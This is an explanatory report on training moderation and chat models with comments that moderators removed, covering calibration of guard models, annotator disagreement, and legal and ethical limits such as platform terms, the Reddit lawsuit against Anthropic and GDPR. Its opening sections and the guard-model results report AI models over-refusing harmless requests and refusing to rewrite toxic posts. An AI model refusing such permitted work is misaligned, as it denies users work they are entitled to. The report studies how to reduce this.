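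Cohere keeps the examples that teach refusal separate from those that teach helpfulness so that it can adjust the balance during training. It found that supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, made the model safer more efficiently than preference training, but that preference training was crucial for limiting over-refusal. Cohere therefore used both for the safety part of its model, with preference pairs mainly reinforcing helpfulness and fine-tuning reinforcing safety. It saw the same pattern in models of 8 billion and 111 billion parameters.

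Training on a small number of harmless examples may substantially reduce over-refusal. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) describes a model that wrongly refused 64% of harmless test requests such as "How to kill a Python program?" Adding 200 examples of this kind to the training data cut the rate to 18%, with only a minor loss of safety. But the added examples came from the same collection as the test requests, so the improvement could be smaller on requests from other sources.

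Comments that a bot removed and a human moderator then restored would be a good source of such examples. A developer would still have to turn them into requests, such as asking the chatbot to translate a comment or explain the joke in it.

People also have legitimate reasons to give a chatbot text that really is abusive. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which chat models had to rewrite hateful posts without the hate. The models tended to refuse the more toxic posts, which most need rewriting. A moderator who asks a chatbot to explain a removal could run into the same problem. Training examples should therefore include harmless tasks that quote removed comments, or the model may learn to refuse whenever it reads a slur.

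### What calibration means

A model that judges comments is perfectly calibrated if

P(the comment breaks a rule | the model gives probability p) = p

for every value of p. Of all the comments to which it gives a 70% probability, 70% should break a rule. Researchers usually measure the mismatch by sorting a model's decisions into groups, or bins, with similar confidence. The expected calibration error, or ECE, as Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) define it in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, is

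ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of decisions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model is 90% confident on 100 comments and correct on 70 of them, and 60% confident on another 100 and correct on 60. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10, or 10%.

A model can be well calibrated without being useful. If 5% of comments break a rule, a model that gives every comment a 5% probability of breaking it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish comments that break the rule from those that don't.

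Calibration matters when someone acts on the probabilities. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, gives a rule for choosing between leaving a comment up and removing it. If wrongly removing a comment costs C_r and wrongly leaving one up costs C_l, removal is the cheaper choice when

p > C_r / (C_r + C_l)

A community that considers wrongly removing a comment three times as bad as wrongly leaving one up should remove only comments whose predicted chance of breaking the rules is above 75%. This threshold works only if the predictions are calibrated, so that about 75% of the comments scored at 75% do break the rules.

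### The chance of removal

A model trained on removals learns to estimate the chance that a moderator removes a comment. Ye and colleagues define their classifier's output in exactly this way. That chance depends on more than whether the comment breaks a rule:

P(removed) = P(violation) × P(removed | violation) + P(no violation) × P(removed | no violation)

Moderators miss many violations, so the two probabilities can differ widely. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022) estimates how many comments in 97 large subreddits broke any of eight widely shared norms, such as those against personal attacks and bigotry. Classifiers picked out possible violations, and paid annotators checked a sample of them. By the paper's estimates, moderators had removed only 4.9% of the violations in 2016–17 and 10.5% in December 2020.

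Suppose a model recognises all of these violations but can't tell which ones a moderator will notice. If it is calibrated to the 2020 removals, it should give each violation about a 10.5% probability of removal, which greatly understates the chance that the comment breaks a norm. The gap is probably smaller by each subreddit's own standards, because some subreddits allow vulgar or sexual comments that count as violations here.

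Training on equal numbers of removed and surviving comments, as Park, Seering and Bernstein did, distorts the probabilities in the other direction. It stops a model from just learning that removals are rare, but the scores then need correcting. If r is the real removal rate and the odds are p / (1 − p), the correction is

real odds = odds in the balanced data × r / (1 − r)

Ye and colleagues found a 1.8% removal rate in English subreddits. At that rate, if a model trained on balanced data predicts a 90% chance of removal, the corresponding chance on the live site is about 14%.

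### What wrong decisions do to a probability

Suppose a comment has a true probability p of breaking a rule, and moderators make the wrong decision at random on a share e of comments. They can remove the comment in two ways. It breaks a rule and they judge it correctly, or it breaks no rule and they judge it wrongly. The probability of removal is therefore

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

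If e is 0.1, a comment with a true probability of 0.95 gets 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.1 = 0.86. Random errors pull every probability towards 0.5. A comment with a true probability of 0.80 gets 0.74, so a community that removes comments at 0.75 or above would wrongly leave it up.

A developer who knew e could undo the damage with p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e). But e is hard to find out, because the rate at which moderators disagree isn't the rate at which they are wrong. Their errors aren't symmetrical either. If moderators wrongly remove a share a of acceptable comments and miss a share b of violations, the formula becomes

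q = a + (1 − a − b)p

The last column of this table uses invented rates of 1% for wrong removals and 90% for missed violations. The 90% rate is close to the 2020 estimate.

| True chance of a violation | Chance of removal, 10% random errors | Chance of removal, 1% wrong removals and 90% missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 5.5% |
| 95% | 86% | 9.6% |

Missed violations distort the probabilities far more than the random errors. The comments stay in the same order in both columns, so a developer who only wants to send the worst 1% to a human could still use the scores. In practice, though, the order also changes, because moderators miss some kinds of violation more often than others. Park, Seering and Bernstein found that moderators were most likely to act on pornography and bigotry, and least likely to act on inflammatory political claims and on misogynistic or vulgar slurs.

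### One final label or a 60/40 split

If three of five moderators would remove a comment, a developer can store the single label "removed" or keep the split as a probability of 0.6. Training usually minimises a loss that depends on the probability p the model gives to removal. The two choices lead to different losses:

- **Single label:** −ln(p), which is lowest when p is 1.
- **60/40 split:** −0.6 ln(p) − 0.4 ln(1 − p), which is lowest when p is 0.6.

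A model that predicts 0.99 has a loss of 0.01 on the single label, but 1.85 on the team's split. Training on the single label therefore pushes the model toward certainty about a comment the team disagreed on.

Single labels do less harm when each one records the decision of a moderator picked at random. If 60% of a large team would remove a certain kind of comment, about 60% of the labels on such comments would be removals, and the model could still learn that probability. Majority votes lose this information, because a random panel of five would vote to remove such a comment about 68% of the time. A model trained on the panels' decisions would learn 68%, which is right for a panel but too high for the next individual moderator.

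*Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) keeps individual judgements separate for this reason. Its model estimates the chance that each survey respondent would remove a given comment, adjusted to match respondents' actual removal decisions. The researchers use these estimates to calculate the chance that, say, at least three of five people would remove the comment. The model's AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.74 for a model that used only the text, although respondents agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance. The model also understated differences between groups, predicting gaps about half the real size on the most toxic comments.

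### Training on disagreement

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that developers should generally train on the full split, because people often disagree for legitimate reasons. The most useful test is *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026), which examines how much of the benefit requires such training. It used 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram, each rated mild, moderate or severe by up to five paid annotators. All five chose the same level for only 4.1% of the comments.

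The researchers trained two otherwise identical versions of a model, one on the majority label and one on the annotators' split. They then compared the predicted splits with the real ones using the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences. Lower scores are better, and the researchers estimate that even a perfect model would score 0.069 here, because five annotators are only a small sample of opinion.

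| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 |
| The same, with overall confidence corrected | 0.182 |
| The same, with a 12-number correction fitted to the splits | 0.144 |
| Trained on the splits, with the same 12-number correction | 0.137 |

Most of the improvement came from correcting a finished model, and retraining on the splits added little. Accuracy hardly differed between the two versions, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed how badly the first version represented disagreement.

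*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) reports that studies of this kind rarely include label smoothing, a simple control that moves a fixed amount of probability off the majority label without using the annotators' votes. Bisharat and colleagues did include it, and with the 12-number correction, the smoothed model scored 0.143, barely better than the 0.144 without smoothing. Most of the small gain from retraining therefore came from the annotators' votes.

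The 12-number correction worked equally well when the researchers fitted it to one annotator's label per comment. This is the most encouraging result for developers with moderation logs, because most removals have only one decision attached. But the correction might work less well on real removals, because the annotators rated every comment independently, while moderators choose which comments to look at and whoever acts last decides a dispute.

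Keeping the split doesn't settle the hard cases. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained three models on posts that three annotators had each labelled hateful, offensive or normal. They focused on posts that the annotators agreed were harmful but disagreed on whether to call hateful or just offensive.

| What the model learned from | Accuracy on all disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong on hateful-or-offensive disputes |
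|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 57.9% | 71% |
| The annotators' split | 57.7% | 65% |
| Each annotator separately, then averaged | 54.5% | 50% |

The models that learned from disagreement were less confident in their mistakes but no more accurate. Accuracy is an odd measure here because it counts agreement with a two-to-one majority. Lower confidence in mistakes is also weak evidence of better calibration, because a model that became less confident about everything would also be less confident in its mistakes.

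A shared probability can also represent some people better than others, because one number per comment can't represent two groups that disagree about it. In a separate test on irony, Bisharat and colleagues found that training on the split improved the match with both men's and women's judgements, but the match with women's remained worse by about as much as before.

### How well calibrated moderation models are

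The formulas for label errors assume that a model learns the labels' probabilities accurately, but models that judge harmful text tend to be overconfident. Liu and colleagues tested nine such guard models on 12 public datasets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for users' requests and 11.4% for chatbots' responses. Several models were more than 90% confident in most of their decisions.

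Newer guard models vary in how well they are calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 8.75% for its own model, LLaDA-Guard, and finds that Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate models tested, gives much less reliable probabilities. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that gives only a verdict with one that reasons first. The verdict-only guard had an ECE of 4.3%, while the reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, which leaves a developer almost no room to adjust the threshold.

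Overconfidence is often easy to reduce. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose language models on seven safety benchmarks, with about equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, and found that all six were overconfident. Hu then used temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by one number chosen to fit a set of labelled examples. If that number is 2, a probability of 97% becomes 85% and 50% stays the same. Temperature scaling cut the models' expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any of their decisions.

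Temperature scaling can't fix a model that flags too much, because it doesn't change the model's decisions. In Hu's test, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones, yet it had the lowest expected calibration error of the five models Hu ranked. Developers therefore have to measure wrong flags and missed violations separately from calibration.

These tests used benchmark labels. Yadav used 142,658 comments from news sites, each labelled with the share of human raters who had called it toxic. Like Jev and Laya, the model was cheap and returned probabilities instead of text. When it gave a comment a 97% probability of being toxic, on average only 49% of raters had called the comment toxic. Yadav also tested 14 leading chat models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini 3, and their ECE ranged from 5% to 19%. That comparison used only 56 comments,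 so it is weak evidence of which chat model is best.

Yadav found almost no relationship between a model's uncertainty about a comment and how much people disagree about it, and Bisharat and colleagues found only a weak one. Developers who want to show moderators that a comment is contested will probably need a separate estimate of disagreement. The model's confidence may be enough for choosing which comments a person should check. When Bisharat and colleagues sent 30% of comments to humans, using the annotators' actual disagreement as well as the model's confidence raised accuracy on the rest only from 77.0% to 77.2%.

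Mazzoni and Failla come closest to testing confidence against moderators' own decisions. They gave Jev a subreddit's rules and five similar past cases, then had it identify which rule, if any, a comment broke. On the general test set, Jev's confidence was at least 80% for 41% of its decisions, and 67.6% of those were correct. In six large communities, its confidence was that high for 45% of decisions, and 79.5% of those were correct. If its confidence were well calibrated, at least 80% of these high-confidence decisions would be correct in both tests. Half the test comments broke a rule, a much higher share than on a live forum, so the figures could be quite different in use.

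### Removed text in pretraining

No study appears to have measured how pretraining on removed text affects a chat model's calibration. The effect probably depends on whether the developer marks the text as removed. Without that mark, the model can't learn from a comment how likely removal is. It can't learn this if the developer excludes the comment either, and it might then have fewer examples of some kinds of abuse to learn from.

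A tag can teach it, at least in principle. With Maini and colleagues' warning tag, which fills 5% of positions in unsafe text,

P(tag next) ≈ 0.05 × P(unsafe)

A tag probability of 2% would then mean a 40% chance that the text is unsafe. A developer could use the same design with a tag for removals, divide the tag's probability by 0.05, and compare the result with moderators' decisions on comments left out of training. The comparison would also test Sam and colleagues' explanation for the more helpful answers. The developer would have to repeat it after post-training, because teaching a model to refuse could change the probabilities it learned in pretraining.

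## What authors, platforms and the law allow

Even if a developer shows that training on a set of removed comments makes a model more accurate, the developer may have no right to use them. Suppose a bot removes a post from a medical forum because the title is in the wrong format. The post might be good training text, but it also describes someone's illness, the platform's terms may restrict copying, and the author may since have deleted it.

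### Who took the post down

A post can disappear in several ways, and they say different things about what its author wants.

| What happened | Who decided | What it says about the author's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The author | The author no longer wants the post public |
| Community removal | A volunteer moderator or a bot | Nothing |
| Platform removal | The platform's staff or software | Nothing |
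| Removal of illegal material | The platform or the authorities | The author's wishes don't matter |

An author may delete a post to fix a typo or because it discusses their divorce, and a developer can't tell which. Reagle (2023), in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, found that most of the users he interviewed weren't very worried about copies remaining in archives and datasets, as long as nobody could easily connect the copies to their identity or other activity. This is a reason to remove usernames, but it doesn't mean those users consented to training.

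When moderators remove a post, its author usually wanted people to read it, so the removal gives a developer no new reason to think the author would object to training. Neither removing a post nor leaving it up gives a developer permission to train on it.

A post can be both removed by a moderator and deleted by its author. If a moderator removes a post on Monday and its author deletes it on Tuesday, a developer who checked only on Monday will record only the removal. It is safer to check again before training and drop anything the author has deleted.

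### What Reddit and X require

According to Reddit's *Motion to Remand* (2025), filed in its lawsuit against Anthropic, Reddit's user agreement bars people from exploiting its content commercially without Reddit's agreement, or scraping it (copying pages automatically) without written consent. A commercial developer therefore needs permission even for comments that nobody removed.

Companies that license Reddit's data must "honor public content deletions by Redditors and Reddit". When a user deletes a post, a system called the Compliance API notifies the licensees, who are supposed to delete their copies.

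Pixel Envy's *Reddit's Partner Policies, Applicable to 'A.I.' Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts* quotes Reddit's summary of its policy, which covers posts that users delete and "any content we remove for violating our Content Policy". It isn't clear whether this includes removals by volunteer moderators. The Content Policy is site-wide, and a thread that r/fantasyfootball moderators remove for being about one person's team doesn't violate it. On this wording, a licensee might be free to keep the thread, though individual licences could be stricter.

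Pixel Envy also asks whether anyone can remove a deleted post from a trained model. Deleting the stored copy keeps the post out of future training runs but doesn't change a model already trained on it. The developer would have to retrain the model without the post or try unlearning, which Rathi and Radford found easier to reverse than filtering the training data.

X, formerly Twitter, has broader rules. Its guidance page for developers, *Privacy and control are essential*, requires anyone who stores posts to delete or change them when they are deleted or changed on X. Developers must do this as soon as reasonably possible, or within 24 hours of a request from X or the account's owner. The rule does not distinguish between posts deleted by their authors and posts taken down by X.

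The deletion rule hardly matters any more for large language models. Vidonne (2025) reports in *X ban using its content or API* that in June 2025 X's developer terms banned the use of its content to train or fine-tune a "foundation or frontier model". A developer would need a separate agreement with X to use any posts, even those still public.

Archives have had trouble honouring deletions. Reagle reports in *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion* that Pushshift required users to make a separate removal request and was slow to act on it. Some people used the archive to find deleted messages. A developer who gets Reddit text from an old archive may therefore have posts that their authors deleted years ago.

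### Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, in a California state court in June 2025. Reddit alleges that Anthropic broke Reddit's user agreement, profited unfairly from the site's content, burdened its servers, interfered with its contracts with users and competed unfairly. Unlike other suits against AI companies, this one doesn't allege copyright infringement (Fortune, 2025).

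Of Reddit's claims against Anthropic, only the one about users' contracts concerns deleted posts. Reddit argues that it promised users control over their content, and that Anthropic made this promise harder to keep by copying posts without a licence or the Compliance API. Reddit says a post written "during a moment of vulnerability" and later deleted could remain in Anthropic's data and models. It also says Anthropic's bots visited its site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them.

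As evidence, Reddit quotes Claude's statement that it can't tell whether its training data came from deleted posts. This is weak evidence because a chatbot generally can't inspect its training data, so its answer reveals little about what records Anthropic keeps. The lack of deletion notices is a stronger point, since a company that doesn't receive them would need another way to find out which posts to drop.

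So far, the courts have mostly considered whether Reddit's case against Anthropic is a copyright case. US copyright law overrides a state-law claim when copyright covers that kind of work and the right claimed is equivalent to one that copyright grants. A claim survives if it depends on something beyond the violation of such a right. Anthropic moved the case to federal court in July 2025, arguing that Reddit's complaint was essentially about copying.

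Judge Trina Thompson disagreed in March 2026 and sent the case back to the state court. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) explains that the extra element in the claim about users' contracts was Reddit's duty to protect users' privacy, together with the allegation that Anthropic had bypassed technical measures meant to safeguard it. She also wrote in her order that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, points out that such statements rest on Reddit's allegations, and that the order decides only which court hears the case.

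Anthropic raised the copyright argument again at a state court hearing on August 12, 2026. The judge seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy point but gave no sign of how he would rule, according to Miller (2026) in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*.

The outcome is hard to predict, partly because another court has treated similar claims differently. Reddit is also suing the AI search company Perplexity and a data company, SerpApi, in New York. Mealey's reported in *Judge* (2026) that a federal judge there let Reddit proceed with its claim that the companies had evaded technical protections, but dismissed its state-law claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment because copyright law overrode them.

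If Reddit wins in California, developers without a licence will have more reason to track which posts authors have deleted. The case is less likely to settle what developers may do with posts that moderators removed, because the privacy promises Reddit describes are about users' control over their own posts.

### Data protection law in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about people who can be identified. A comment under a made-up name may be covered if it mentions the writer's town, job and illness. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, including when a company has processed it unlawfully. Deleting a forum post doesn't send that request to every company with a copy, and the author may not know which companies to ask.

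The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (EDPB, 2024) that an AI model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, the model must pose only an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data from it or get such data in reply to a query, even by accident. Otherwise, data protection law can apply to the model as well as to the stored text.

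Developers can process personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest". The EDPB describes three steps for deciding whether they do.

1. **Identify the interest.** It has to be lawful, clearly stated and real. A chatbot that assists users or a system that detects fraudulent behaviour could qualify.
2. **Check that the data is necessary.** If a less intrusive method would work just as well, the developer should use that.
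3. **Weigh the interest against people's rights.** This includes whether they could reasonably expect someone to use their data in this way.

A developer who wants to teach a model the norms of a medical forum could probably pass the first step, but the second is harder. If invented comments would teach the norms equally well, the developer doesn't need real patients' stories. The developer has a stronger case for using real comments when the aim is to teach the model how moderators treat cases that nobody would think to invent.

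The opinion doesn't cover content removed by moderators, but the third step seems harder to pass for removed comments than for those left up. Regulators may consider, among other things, whether the data was public, where the developer got it and whether people know it is online. Someone whose post was removed after ten minutes has little reason to expect that a company kept a copy.

The EDPB suggests several ways to reduce the harm to people's rights. Developers can replace names with fake ones, skip sites whose owners object to scraping, and erase data on request even where Article 17 doesn't require it. They can also wait a reasonable time between collecting text and using it, so that people can object. Waiting also lets developers record any comment removals that are later reversed.

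Regulators can fine a developer or order it to erase the part of a dataset that it processed unlawfully. If that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or even the model, provided this is proportionate. Partial erasure would be much easier for a developer that stores removed comments separately and records which models were trained on them. The opinion dates from December 2024 and leaves most questions for regulators to decide case by case, so developers should check for later decisions and changes in the law.

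### Illegal material

Knowingly possessing sexual images of children is a crime in the United States and many other countries. A warning label doesn't make such an image legal to keep, and a moderator's note that it shows a child would make it hard for a developer to claim ignorance. The US ban on possession covers images and video, while some countries, including Canada, also ban certain written material. Comments can also link to illegal images.

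Crawlers can sometimes still access images that moderators have removed. The Markup's *The Shadows of Removed Posts Are Hiding in Plain Sight on Reddit* (2021) describes a nude image that moderators of a sexual subreddit had removed because they believed it "contains minors". The image remained visible through the comment history of the moderator who removed it, so a crawler could have copied both the image and the reason for its removal.

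Developers can also collect such material without meaning to. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion images, included links to over 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. Developers had used parts of the list to train image generators. LAION, the non-profit that made the list, withdrew it and released a cleaned version in August 2024.

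LAION gathered its links from the general web, but a developer who gathers content that moderators have removed is searching the part of a site where illegal images are most likely to be. Collecting only text, and discarding any links in it, would avoid most of this risk.

### The moderators' work

Removals on Reddit also involve work by volunteer moderators. A company that trains a commercial model on thousands of their decisions benefits from that work for free, and may use it to build a product that replaces them. On this view, the company should get the moderators' agreement first.

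The argument for getting moderators' agreement is mainly about fairness. US copyright law doesn't protect bare facts, and "removed under Rule 3" is little more than a fact, though a moderator's written explanation might be protected. Reddit says it consulted a group of moderators about its policy on public content, but their feedback isn't a substitute for the agreement of every moderator whose decisions a licensee might use.

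Some moderators have chosen to let anyone read their logs by inviting the publicmodlogs account to their communities. This is the usual defence of using the data, and it is a good one for research, since studying how a forum applies its rules is an obvious use of a public log. It is weaker for commercial training, because a team that opens its log so that members can hold it to account hasn't necessarily agreed to supply a company with labels. Publishing a log also doesn't waive Reddit's terms, and the people whose removed comments appear in it had no say.

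A developer training a commercial model would do better to ask the moderators for permission as well as the platform. The developer could offer them a useful moderation tool in return, and let them withdraw their records from future training.

### What a developer can still do

The remaining choices depend on who took the text down. The table applies to commercial developers who have permission to use the platform's other text.

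| What happened | Training on the text | Using the decision without the text |
|---|---|---|
| The author deleted it | No, unless the author agrees | Of little use, since no moderator judged it |
| Community moderators removed it | Possible, with or without a label, if the licence and privacy law allow it | Possible, ideally with the moderators' agreement |
| The platform removed it | No under Reddit's policy for licensees, if it broke the site-wide rules | Possible if the platform supplies the record |
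| It was an illegal image | No | Only as a count or category, with no copy or link |

Keeping a moderation decision without the comment's text means storing a record like "comment removed, balcony gardening forum, Rule 3". Enough of these records would show which rules moderators enforce and how often. They wouldn't show what an unhelpful comment looks like, so a model couldn't learn from them which comments a community considers unacceptable.

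A developer could store each post's ID so that others can look up the text if it is still available. X's *Restricted use cases* allows people to share up to 1.5 million post IDs with one recipient in 30 days, with no limit for non-commercial academic research. But looking up a removed post normally won't return its text, so IDs are more useful for posts that moderators approved or restored.

Moderators could also invent comments that break a rule in the same way as the ones they removed. In the gardening forum, "Basil costs two dollars. Buy another one." might become "Just get a plastic plant." A model can learn the same norm from the new comment, which doesn't copy anyone's words. Writing thousands of them would be a lot of work, but a few hundred might be enough for a single community. If a language model wrote the drafts, moderators would still need to check that each one breaks the rule.
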